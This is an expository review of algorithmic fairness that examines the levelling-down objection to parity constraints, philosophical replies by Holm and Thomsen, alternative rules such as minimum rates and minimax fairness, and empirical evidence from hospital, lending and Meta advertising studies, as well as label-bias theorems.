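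Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell brought the objection to machine learning in 2023. They blame the way the field defines its goal, which is to shrink the gap between groups while keeping as much accuracy as possible. A developer can close a gap by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the better-off group. Improving results often takes better data, which an algorithm working on a fixed dataset cannot supply, whereas refusing members of the better-off group at random is enough to worsen theirs.

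Training with a fairness penalty can make every group worse off. Suppose the groups are the same size and the algorithm minimises their average loss, a measure of error, plus the gap between their losses. A model with losses of 0.20 for A and 0.40 for B has a total of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. A model with a loss of 0.42 for both has a total of 0.42, so the algorithm selects it. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) varied the strength of a fairness penalty on three samples of US employment data. The resulting models fell clearly short of the best combinations of losses available for men and women.

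Some of the harm is material, as when a hospital misses cancers that it could have found. Mittelstadt and colleagues also list stigma, loss of solidarity, unequal concern and missed opportunities for substantive equality. Other people may blame a protected group for their own losses even though the group gained nothing. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not claim that levelling down is never justified, but they found that researchers in the field do not do the measurement, reporting or analysis that a justification would need.

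One possible justification is that equality could lead to a better test later. If everyone has to use the same poor test, influential patients have a reason to demand a better one. This extends Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives, but it defends equality as a means of pressure, and it fails if the better test is never developed.

### Holm on duties to treat people equally

The philosopher Sune Holm replies that the objection misunderstands the purpose of parity. Parfit was criticising people who think equality makes the world better, but Holm reads parity as a claim about how decision-makers must treat people, a position known as deontic egalitarianism. On this view, inequality is objectionable when it results from unjust treatment, so a defender of parity need not think the outcome of levelling down is good in any way. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*,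 similarly separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of the resulting distribution.

Holm also draws on John Broome's theory of fairness, which requires a decision-maker to satisfy people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. When there are fewer kidneys than patients with equal claims, a lottery at least gives each patient the same chance. If two applicants who would repay have equal claims to a loan, the lender should likewise give them equal chances.

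Holm's reading shows that a supporter of parity doesn't have to welcome worse outcomes, but not that anyone should bring them about. A kidney that one patient doesn't get goes to another, but a missed tumour in group A frees nothing for group B. A hospital that treated nobody would satisfy all its patients' claims equally, so the duty to satisfy claims equally must sometimes give way to the good of treating people.

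If the hospital has done all it reasonably could with the data, A's better diagnoses do not come from any injustice towards B. If it neglected B, it has wronged B's patients and owes them better diagnoses, which it does not provide by making A's diagnoses worse.

### Thomsen on harm

In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen rejects parity altogether. He considers systems that don't use a person's group membership but disadvantage the group by relying on facts correlated with it. He asks what makes such a system morally bad, and tests three answers on the case of a hospital that uses an algorithm to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. Malignant tumours are fatal without treatment, and the treatment has severe side effects.

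In Thomsen's first test, malignant tumours are more common in the majority, so even a perfect algorithm violates demographic parity, as Hardt and colleagues had pointed out for loans. The hospital could restore parity only by misdiagnosing people. In the second, the algorithm is right about 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nothing can raise the second figure. Equalising accuracy would mean misdiagnosing more majority patients without benefiting anyone. Thomsen applies this objection to true and false positive rates too, so it covers equalised odds. In the third, missed tumours kill majority patients but not minority patients, and the algorithm makes more false alarms relative to missed tumours for the majority. Equalising this balance between the groups would replace some of the majority's false alarms with missed tumours, which would kill patients.

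A committed egalitarian might answer that levelling down is still better in one respect. Thomsen replies that egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, and error rates are often a poor measure of that. Parity also gives as much reason to level down a disadvantaged group as a privileged one. In Kim and colleagues' income test, the original model was far more accurate for Black women than for white men, so a designer could have equalised the rates by making more mistakes about Black women.

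Thomsen proposes replacing parity with the view that indirect discrimination is bad when and because it causes harm. What counts as harm depends on the decision. Any wrong diagnosis is bad for a patient. For a prisoner seeking parole, a high-risk label is bad whether or not it is correct, and a mistaken low-risk label is welcome. This helps explain why unequal accuracy seems to matter more in medicine, while the type of error seems to matter more in criminal justice.

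He argues that an algorithm harms the minority if its designers could make it more accurate for them without making it worse for the majority, but not if no improvement is possible. The hard case is an improvement that would make the algorithm worse for the majority. In that case he considers vulnerability, since the same mistake can do more damage to a person or group that is already badly off.

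Thomsen's objections show that parity is not always worth having, but his second test relies heavily on assuming that nothing can be done for minority patients. He counts lower accuracy as unavoidable when it comes from limits in the developers' data. Those limits may exist because nobody paid to collect more data. If so, a fair comparison should include the algorithm that better data would have allowed.

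Considering only harm also seems to leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some people understand algorithmic fairness as comparative. If a parole board used a stricter standard for one group and a looser one for another, the prisoners under the stricter standard would have a complaint even if total harm were the same as under a common standard and both groups were equally vulnerable. But their complaint would be about unequal standards, and unequal error rates are unreliable evidence of unequal standards.

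### Rules that avoid levelling down

A designer can give priority to a badly served group without requiring equality. Suppose a hospital is choosing a model to detect a cancer. Groups A and B each contain 100 people who have it. Every model wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people in each group, so the models differ only in how many cancers they find.

| Model | Found in A | Found in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
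| 1 | 97 | 72 | 169 |
| 2 | 92 | 76 | 168 |
| 3 | 86 | 80 | 166 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Model 4 is model 3 with about 8% of A's results replaced by random ones, a tenth of which are positive. It is the only model that satisfies equalised odds. It finds as many cancers in B as model 3 does, but six fewer in A. A hospital might still conclude that the constraint had helped B if it compared model 4 only with model 1, which finds the most cancers overall but eight fewer than model 4 in B.

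Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a lowest acceptable rate for every group. If the minimum true positive rate is 75%, the hospital can use model 2, the most accurate one that qualifies. The outcome depends on the minimum chosen. At 70%, model 1 would pass and B would gain nothing. At 85%, no model would pass, and the hospital would have to find a better one or use none.

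Levelling up can also be expensive. In the lending example, a minimum true positive rate of 60% would change nothing for A, but the lender would have to accept a random fifth of B's unlikely repayers. It would make 160 more loans, and 128 of them would end in default. A designer who uses minimum rates to protect people therefore also has to limit the harm from false positives.

A second approach, minimax fairness, minimises the error of the worst-served group. It leads to model 3, where the lower of the two rates is as high as possible. Model 4 has the same lowest rate, so the hospital needs a further rule to break the tie in favour of finding more cancers. Tanji and colleagues note that such ties cause no waste when the training losses have a suitable bowl shape, because no group can then improve on the solution without another losing.

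Minimax fairness gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. A model that found 81 cancers in each group would rank above one that found 97 in A and 80 in B, although the first would miss 15 more cancers overall. If one group's disease is hard to detect with any model, the other groups may lose a great deal so that this group gains very little. Tanji and colleagues mention extensions that spread the priority across several groups.

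The third approach considers only Pareto-efficient models, those where no group can do better without another doing worse. This excludes model 4 and leaves the other three, so the designer needs some way to choose among them. The method that Tanji and colleagues propose, called BADR, makes the choice during training. An inner step finds the model w that minimises

Σ λₐ Fₐ(w),

where Fₐ is the average loss in group a and the weights λₐ are never negative and add up to 1. An outer step adjusts the weights to minimise whatever measure of unfairness the designer has chosen. The two steps run together, so the algorithm does not have to train a complete model for every set of weights.

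The non-negative weights prevent levelling down because a higher loss in any group never improves the inner objective. A fairness penalty, by contrast, can reward an algorithm for making more mistakes about a well-served group. The weights must depend only on a person's group. Some older methods also vary them with the outcome, and so lose the guarantee of efficiency.

If the hospital measures unfairness by the gap in true positive rates, this approach also picks model 3. With a third group, its choice can differ from that of minimax fairness. Suppose one model finds 90, 80 and 80 cancers in three groups of 100, and another finds 82, 79 and 81. If these are the only two models available, both are efficient. Minimax fairness picks the first because its lowest figure is higher (80 against 79), but the second has the smaller gap (3 against 10).

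In tests on real datasets, Tanji and colleagues found that BADR did better on the chosen fairness measure than other efficient methods, including minimax fairness, without reducing accuracy. The guarantee of efficiency requires strongly convex losses, as in regularised logistic regression, so it does not extend to neural networks in general. It also applies to average training losses, which are only a proxy for missed cancers or refused loans. Efficiency alone is a weak standard, since it permits model 1, which misses 28 cancers in B and three in A.

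All three approaches take the available models as given. When a hospital can improve its models, Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives still favours equalised odds. If new data would let the hospital find 86 cancers in B as well as in A, a hospital using model 3 would find six more cancers than before. A hospital bound by equalised odds would find 12 more, because it could also stop randomising A's results. Its incentive to collect the data is twice as strong, but only because it has been missing six cancers in A that it could already have found.

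## What parity constraints did to groups in practice

The earlier hospital and lender examples are imaginary, and different numbers would have changed who lost. To learn what happens to real groups, researchers have trained models on real records with and without parity constraints and compared the results. Most of this work is retrospective. Researchers calculate what a constrained model would have decided about patients, borrowers or defendants whose outcomes they already know, so the constraint didn't affect anyone. The main test of a live system concerns advertisements on Meta's platforms.

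### Hospital records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, used records of 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, records of 26,170 intensive-care patients at another American hospital, and insurance claims for about 8 million people. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, or readmission within 30 days. They then retrained the networks with a penalty for differences between groups' scores. They used different versions of the penalty for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, and tried each at ten strengths. They examined 25 combinations of database, outcome and grouping by race, sex or age.

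One measure was the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Without a penalty, the network that predicted readmission at Stanford had an AUC of 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.66 for Black patients.

The penalties made predictions worse within nearly every group, generally including those whose predictions were already poor. In one case, a penalty aimed at equal opportunity cut a measure of the differences between age groups' readmission scores from 0.041 to 0.001, but it also greatly reduced the AUC for every age group. In another case, the strongest penalty widened the gap between men and women that it was meant to narrow.

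These penalties were strict. Fully satisfying the equalised-odds version would require equal error rates at every threshold, so every group would need the same ROC curve. Because a penalty adds no information about Black patients, the easiest way to bring AUCs of 0.78 and 0.66 together is to lower the higher one. A hospital that wanted equal error rates at only one threshold might lose less performance.

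For readmission at Stanford, the original network's average score for each racial group was within one percentage point of the group's actual rate, which was about 5%. An auditor that tested only for race, with a tolerance of 0.01, would have found nothing to correct, although the network ranked Black patients much less accurately than others.

### Who would benefit from statins

A lower AUC does not necessarily mean worse health. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues therefore estimated how much good each model would do. They used insurance claims for Americans aged 40 to 75 with no history of heart disease who had never taken statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). The models predicted each person's chance of a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years. American guidelines use risk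 thresholds of 7.5% and 20% to advise on statins.

The researchers assumed that a statin removes 27.5% of a patient's risk and does the same amount of harm to everyone. Benefit and harm are equal at the right treatment threshold, so if that threshold is 7.5%, the harm equals 0.275 × 7.5, or about 2.1 percentage points of risk. A patient with a 20% risk gains 5.5 points from treatment, or 3.4 after subtracting the harm. A patient with a 4% risk gains 1.1 points, which is less than the harm, and ends up about 1 point worse off. A model's net benefit for a group is the average of these gains and losses across all its members, counting untreated members as zero.

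In their first experiment, they compared ordinary training on everyone's data with three alternatives: training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in performance between groups, and trying to improve performance for the worst-served group, as minimax fairness does. A few groups gained slightly from an alternative because its scores were better calibrated. But once the researchers adjusted the thresholds to allow for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training. This was true of groups defined by race and sex, and of patients with conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease. The result counts against minimax fairness as well as parity.

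The second experiment added a penalty for violating equalised odds. A weak penalty did little or no harm and improved calibration, because the original model had overestimated risk. A strong penalty reduced net benefit in every racial group. It pushed everyone's score towards the average, so scores were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. This miscalibration caused most of the loss, and Pfohl and colleagues could recover most of the lost benefit by moving the thresholds. But error rates then differed between groups at least as much as they had without the penalty.

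Under the original model, Black patients who would go on to have a heart attack or stroke were the most likely to qualify for a statin, and Asian patients the least likely, in line with how often each group had these events. To equalise these true positive rates, doctors would have to miss more of those Black patients or treat more low-risk people in other groups.

In data on 25,619 people from six long-running American heart studies, an equalised-odds penalty at the two guideline thresholds barely changed the AUC, which fell from 0.827 to 0.822. At the 7.5% threshold, the penalty also narrowed the spread of false positive rates across four groups defined by race and sex, from a standard deviation of 9.4 points to 5.4. But with the penalty, a score of 7.5% corresponded to a real risk of about 4%, and a score of 20% to a real risk of about 44%. A doctor who followed the guidelines would have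 offered statins to many people with little to gain, and might have withheld the most intensive treatment from people with a 40% risk.

Recalibrating the scores separately for each group corrected them at the 7.5% threshold, but widened the gaps between groups in the share of future cases that doctors would miss. At the 20% threshold, where there were few patients to learn from, it made the scores less accurate for some groups. For Black men, a slight overestimate became an underestimate of about 7 points, although the margin of error was wide.

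The statin results depend on a modelled benefit, since nobody gave patients statins based on these scores. Pfohl and colleagues also assumed that insurance claims record heart attacks and strokes equally well for every group, and that doctors can treat any number of people.

### A calculator for children's infections

Doctors use UTICalc to estimate the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. If the risk is at least 2%, the calculator recommends collecting urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The first version used race as a predictor. In 2022 its developers replaced race with the length of the fever and any history of infection. The change narrowed a gap in error rates without imposing a parity constraint, so it can be used to check whether a smaller gap means better outcomes.

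In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on the records of 292 children. The gap in true positive rates between Black children and others fell from about 44 percentage points to 14, although both estimates are very uncertain. The new version changed the recommendation for many children.

| | Black children | Other children |
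|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

Anderson and colleagues then used a decision tree to estimate how each child would fare after testing and treatment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average result was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one. The difference between the two racial groups did not change significantly either.

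The study concludes that equalising true positive rates need not improve outcomes for patients. But its measure of outcomes is based on the cost of emergency visits, catheters and antibiotics. If a doctor misses an infection, the measure counts only another visit and a course of drugs, not the child's pain or any lasting damage. The study is therefore better evidence that the new version had little effect on medical bills than that it had little effect on health.

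### Levelling down in image recognition

Some of the clearest cases of levelling down come from image recognition. According to *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), Zietlow and colleagues showed in 2022 that fairness methods reduced performance for every group, and most for the group that had been best served. Maheshwari and colleagues later found a similar pattern in images and text for groups defined by several traits at once. The methods harmed the best-served group without helping the worst-served one.

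Zietlow and colleagues argue that this happens because large image networks can fit their training pictures almost perfectly, even under a constraint. A network that makes no mistakes in training has zero error for every group, so it meets the constraint without learning anything more about the group it serves badly. On new pictures, the gap between groups reappears, and the constrained network does worse for every group than an unconstrained one.

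More informative data can help where a constraint does not, as it did for dark-skinned women in Kim and colleagues' face tests.

### Loans, incomes and arrests

Chen and colleagues tested whether levelling down also occurs with tabular data, the rows of facts about people that lenders and courts typically use. They took five public datasets, including the COMPAS data and a large set of American incomes, and trained four kinds of model on each. They then applied eight fairness methods to 32 tasks with one protected trait each, such as predicting income with groups defined by sex. They repeated every test 20 times.

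The disadvantaged group usually gained. Its true positive rate rose significantly in 142 of the 256 combinations of method and task and fell in 11, while the advantaged group's rate fell in 130 and rose in 19. When the researchers defined four groups by two traits, the least favoured group's rate rose in 43 of 84 combinations and fell in four. These results are the best evidence against the claim that parity constraints generally harm the groups they protect.

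One of the eight methods adjusts a trained model's decisions to equalise both error rates, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. The table gives its average effect over the 32 tasks.

| | Advantaged group, before | Advantaged group, after | Disadvantaged group, before | Disadvantaged group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive decisions | 48.9% | 46.5% | 34.8% | 39.2% |
| True positive rate | 70.4% | 66.0% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
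| False positive rate | 33.4% | 32.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |

The changes resemble those in the lending example but are much smaller. The advantaged group's true positive rate fell by about 4 points, compared with 26 in the example. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by less than 3 points and its false positive rate by nearly 6, which suggests that most of its extra positive decisions went to people without the outcome. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose significantly in only 14 of the 32 tasks, and fell in three.

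Whether the disadvantaged group benefited therefore depends on how a mistaken positive decision affects the person who receives it. Chen and colleagues count such a decision as a benefit, whereas the statin study counted treating a low-risk patient as a harm. The same model could be judged beneficial by the first standard because it gave a group more positive decisions, and harmful by the second because too many of those decisions were mistakes.

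Another reason these results differ from those for images is statistical. Under the fairness methods, the tabular models still made mistakes on about 9% of their training data, so the constraints had errors to redistribute, and their effects were similar on new data.

Chen and colleagues also tried to help the disadvantaged group without taking anything from the advantaged group. They applied a method called MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and left the advantaged group's original decisions unchanged. Compared with using MirrorFair on everyone, this raised the advantaged group's true positive rate in 16 of the 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The disadvantaged group did about equally well either way, and overall accuracy was the same in 28 tasks. The gap between the two groups' true positive rates was wider in seven tasks and narrower in two, so a regulator who looked only at the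 gap would have preferred using MirrorFair on everyone, which took more from the advantaged group.

The total share of people who received a positive decision was only about one percentage point higher than when MirrorFair applied to everyone. A lender might accept that increase, but a programme with a fixed number of places could not.

### Programmes with limited places

In 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani used past data from education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety to study programmes that could each help only a limited number of people. They set a separate threshold for each group so that a programme would reach a similar share of the people in need in every group. This greatly reduced the gaps between groups with a negligible loss of accuracy, measured as the share of chosen people who were in need.

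This is plausible because people close to the cut-off have similar risks. Suppose a programme gives ten places to people who each have a 0.40 chance of needing help, instead of to ten people who each have a 0.42 chance. On average, it will reach only 0.2 fewer people in need. But ten people will have lost their places to ten others, so a programme can move many places between groups while reaching only slightly fewer people in need.

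Parity constraints can also shift benefits away from the group they are meant to protect. In Corbett-Davies and colleagues' care programme, equal opportunity barely changed the number of high-cost patients enrolled but nearly halved the number of Black patients. The trade-off would have looked negligible from the total alone. Rodolfa and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that equal opportunity can be achieved with little overall loss, but it does not show which groups bear that loss. It also does not cover equalised odds, which constrains a second error rate.

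### Meta's settlement on housing advertisements

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Justice Department about discrimination in housing advertisements. Even if an advertiser does not target people by race or sex, Meta's algorithms may show an advertisement mostly to one group, partly because they estimate who is likely to click on it. Under the settlement, Meta must keep the make-up of the audience that sees a housing advertisement close to that of the audience eligible to see it.

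The settlement measures the difference with what it calls variance, which is not the usual statistical quantity. For each group g, let e be the group's share of all the advertisements that Meta showed to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days, and let d be its share of the showings of this particular advertisement. Then

variance = ½ Σ |e − d|,

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose men and women each account for half of the showings to the eligible audience, but this advertisement goes to men 40% of the time and to women 60% of the time. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men.

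The formula contains no outcome, such as whether a viewer wanted a home or could have rented one, so the rule equalises delivery, as demographic parity would, rather than error rates. It can show how a parity rule behaves in use, but not what equalised odds would do.

Meta does not have to meet the limits for every advertisement. The table gives the share of housing advertisements that must meet each one.

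| Limit on variance | At least 300 showings | At least 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

To comply, Meta built the Variance Reduction System. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The system raises or lowers the housing advertiser's bid to bring the ad's audience closer to the target. Advertisers do not see these adjustments or what they cost.

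Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing advertisements. The rule counts showings, not people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would satisfy it perfectly. It also counts large and small advertisements equally. The targets allow Meta to exempt 19% of advertisements from the 10% limit on race. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data, exempting the largest 19% would exempt 79% of all showings. This calculation shows what the settlement permits, and there is no evidence that Meta has done it.

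### What the paired advertisements showed

Imana and colleagues then tested the live system by running two copies of each advertisement, one with the system on and one with it off. They used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and declared one copy of each as housing to turn the system on. They could not use real housing advertisements because Meta might have rejected the undeclared copies. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. To keep the two copies from competing with each other, they targeted them at separate lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex.

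Of the 36 pairs, 18 measured variance by race and 18 by sex. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 cases without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the system.

The system therefore did what the settlement required, but it also reduced the number of different people who saw an advertisement by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%.

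The researchers looked more closely at the hair product, whose advertisement Meta's algorithms would otherwise have shown mostly to Black users and women. In four of the six pairs, both groups they compared lost reach when the system was on. In a fifth pair, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. This is levelling down in a working system, although six pairs of $20 advertisements are not enough to show how common it is.

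Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, but it seems to have less effect there. Without the system, 60–65% of the hair product ad's showings went to Black users. The share was 43–44% when the researchers declared the ad as housing, but 55–60% when they declared it as employment or credit.

Simulations had already suggested that levelling down was possible. In a 2024 study cited by Imana and colleagues, Joachim Baumann and others modelled simplified advertising markets and found that fairness rules could reduce access for everyone unless the modellers excluded solutions that lowered the total number of ad showings. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which constraints meant to promote fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

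### Reaching more people in every group

An audience can be balanced without this loss of reach. Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method, which splits a $20 budget into separate $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They compared it with Meta's system in another 36 pairs. In the great majority, the split budget reached more Black people, more White people, more men and more women. Because the total budget was the same, it also cost less to reach each person.

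The comparison shows that much of the loss came from the way Meta implemented the rule. The researchers compared the split budget with Meta's system, not with unconstrained delivery, so the comparison does not rule out some loss from equal delivery itself. Equal budgets can also produce unequal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. Most advertisers do not know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would have to split the budget for them using its own estimates.

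Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements count the people an advertisement reaches instead of the times it appears. They also suggest barring Meta's system from reducing the total number of showings. Meta could then no longer balance an advertisement's audience by showing it less often to everyone, though it could still move showings from one group to another.

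## When the recorded outcomes are biased

Apart from the tests on Meta, most of the evidence so far comes from comparing predictions with recorded outcomes, such as defaults, arrests and medical costs. If the records are systematically wrong about one group, which researchers call label bias, the conclusions can reverse. A constraint that seems to make a lender less accurate may make it better at predicting who would really repay, and an auditor that seems to remove errors may add them.

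### An auditor with the wrong records

In a modified version of the lending example, B has the same makeup as A. Each group has 500 people with a 0.8 chance of repaying and 500 with a 0.2 chance, so half of each group would repay. The records for A are right, but a clerical fault marks a random 40% of B's repayers as defaulters. As a result, only 30% of B appear to repay. The rate appears to be 48% for B's good risks and 12% for its bad risks.

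Multiaccuracy requires a model's scores to be right on average for B, but the auditor can check them only against the records, so they must average 0.30. If the model began with correct scores, averaging 0.50, the auditor would find them 0.20 too high and lower them. Squared error in B would fall by 0.04 against the records but rise by 0.04 against the true outcomes. More data with the same fault would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong average. Multicalibration and the do-no-harm theorem don't protect against this, because they rely on the same records.

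An auditor that could identify B's good risks would lower their scores to 0.48. A lender with a single threshold of 0.5 would then refuse everyone in B while believing it held both groups to the same standard.

### How equal opportunity can undo the damage

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, use a model with five assumptions to prove that an equal-opportunity constraint can lead a lender to the right decisions, even though the lender checks the constraint on the biased records.

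- Each group has its own most accurate decision rule, and the two rules accept the same share p of their groups.
- A person's true outcome differs from the rule's prediction with probability η, which is below a half and the same for everyone. The groups' base rates are therefore equal, at p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η.
- The data on A are sound. In B, people with a positive outcome stay in the data with probability β₊ and people with a negative outcome with probability β₋. This is under-representation bias.
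- Each positive outcome that remains in B's data turns into a negative one with probability ν. This is labelling bias, and it never turns a negative into a positive.
- Both biases strike at random among people in B with the same true outcome. The lender has unlimited data and can use a person's group.

Let r be B's share of the population. Blum and Stangl's theorem says that the most accurate rule on the biased data, among those that satisfy equal opportunity there, is also the most accurate rule in truth, provided that

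(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0 and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

If the first condition fails, refusing everybody looks better on the records than the right rule does, and if the second fails, accepting everybody does. Both conditions hold when B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, however large either bias is, unless it erases all of B's positive outcomes.

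The altered lending example fits this model, with r = 0.5, p = 0.5, η = 0.2, ν = 0.4 and nobody missing from the data. The left-hand sides are 0.28 and 0.68, so the theorem applies. For each constraint, the table shows the rule that is most accurate on the records.

| | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans in A | 500 | 500 | 586 |
| Loans in B | 0 | 500 | 500 |
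| Correct decisions out of 2,000, by the records | 1,500 | 1,480 | 1,394 |
| Correct decisions out of 2,000, in truth | 1,300 | 1,600 | 1,514 |

By the records, equal opportunity lowers accuracy from 75% to 74%. In truth, it raises accuracy from 65% to 80%.

It works because the records miss B's repayers at random. The repayers they do show are a fair sample of all B's repayers, so a rule's true positive rate in B is the same on the records as in truth. The right rule accepts 80% of repayers in both groups, so it passes the test. To pass, a lender that refused everyone in B would also have to refuse everyone in A, where the records would show how much money that would lose.

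Equalised odds does worse because the hidden repayers count as defaulters. Under the right rule, B's recorded false positive rate is 37%, compared with 20% in A. To close this false gap, the lender lends to 114 bad risks in A and refuses 29 good ones. The result is still better than no constraint, but Blum and Stangl's table lists equalised odds as failing under labelling bias because it does not recover the best rule.

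Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity. If half of B's positive cases are missing from the data, a perfect rule that accepts half of A will seem to accept only a third of B, so demographic parity would rule it out. But demographic parity would succeed in the altered lending example, because nobody is missing and the groups contain equal numbers of good risks. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives general conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule. In a simulated bank with faulty repayment records, Baumann found that only two of the methods tested countered the fault: demographic parity by post-processing, and leaving the protected trait out of the model.

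Leaving out the trait works in the lending example too. With A and B pooled, good risks appear to repay 64% of the time and bad risks 16%, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right decisions. But this works only if the same facts predict repayment in both groups. Blum and Stangl point out that if one rule were best for both, the lender could learn it from A's data. Their result matters most when the groups need different rules.

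### When the true base rates differ

The theorem needs the right rule to satisfy equal opportunity in the first place. In Blum and Stangl's model, that rule's true positive rate is

p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η],

which depends on p unless outcomes are perfectly predictable. In the original lending example, p is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, which gives the familiar rates of 80% and 50%. The right rule therefore breaks the constraint even when the records are perfect.

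With the clerical fault added to the original example, an unconstrained lender refuses everyone in B and makes 1,480 correct decisions. Under equal opportunity, it lends to B's 200 good risks, as it should, but refuses 37.5% of A's good risks, just as it did when the records were correct. B gains 120 correct decisions and A loses about 112, so the total barely changes. Correcting the records instead would raise the total to 1,600.

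Blum and Stangl accept that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but argue that the assumption is reasonable in others, such as when two groups commit a crime about equally often and police arrest one group far more. Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem to less tidy data, including cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others'. The rule the lender hopes to recover must still satisfy equal opportunity. They also show that recovery can fail when the same bias recurs at successive stages of a data pipeline.

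The assumption that errors strike at random is just as important. Lenders see repayments only from people who got loans, a difficulty known as selective labels, so they must guess or ignore what the others would have done. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a lender fills in the missing outcomes, the recorded true positive rate equals the real one multiplied by

κ = Pr(Y = 1) / Pr(Ỹ = 1),

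where Ỹ is the outcome on record, real or filled in. This factor can differ between groups, so equal recorded rates can hide unequal real ones. In the extreme case, a lender that counted every refused applicant as a defaulter would have a recorded true positive rate of 100% in every group, however many good applicants it had refused.

### Is the accuracy trade-off an artefact?

Some researchers argue that the conflict between fairness and accuracy comes from measuring accuracy against biased labels. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this by adding bias to data whose true labels they knew. In one experiment they treated the rearrest records in the COMPAS data as the truth, created biased labels from them, and trained classifiers on those labels. They measured fairness by how close the decisions came to demographic parity.

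Fairer classifiers were often less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate against the original labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias. However, Wick and colleagues had chosen the test cases so that the two groups had equal base rates. When they kept the real difference in base rates, fairness reduced accuracy when label bias was low and improved it only once the bias was large enough. NeurIPS praised the idea in its decision on the paper but reported that reviewers were still dissatisfied with the experiments.

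Real data with both biased and better labels are rare. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 school pupils that contains people's predictions of how each pupil would do, which are the biased labels, and the actual results. They trained models on the predictions using several fairness methods. Fairer models matched the predictions less well but the actual results better, and the methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the predictions did worse on the actual results. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, though it comes from one small dataset.

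Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They assume that the labels are correct and that the bias is in the other data, which separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in the disadvantaged group. In their example, qualified people in both groups average 4 on an exam, while unqualified people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, with the same spread around each average. Enforcing equal opportunity then lowers accuracy on the exam data. They prove that there is always some ideal distribution of the data on which the constrained rule would be both fair and as accurate as possible.

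This proof supports less than it seems to, because one can imagine outcomes that would make any rule perfect. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal data are not unique. A designer still needs a reason to think that the ideal data describe real people. Their other result is more useful in practice. It shows that new information about a group makes its members easier to classify exactly when adding it to the existing data improves predictions of the outcome. This supports Hardt and colleagues' case for making lenders collect better data.

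In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) define the ideal as a world in which protected traits have no causal effect on outcomes. They adjust real data to approximate that world, where base rates are equal by design and the conflicts between fairness measures therefore disappear. But an outcome can have an unjust cause and still be recorded correctly. If past discrimination left someone without savings, they might have repaid a loan in a fairer world but may still default in this one, and the default will hurt them. Accurate predictions for the fairer world may help decide what society owes them, but a lender can't use those predictions to judge whether this loan will do them good.

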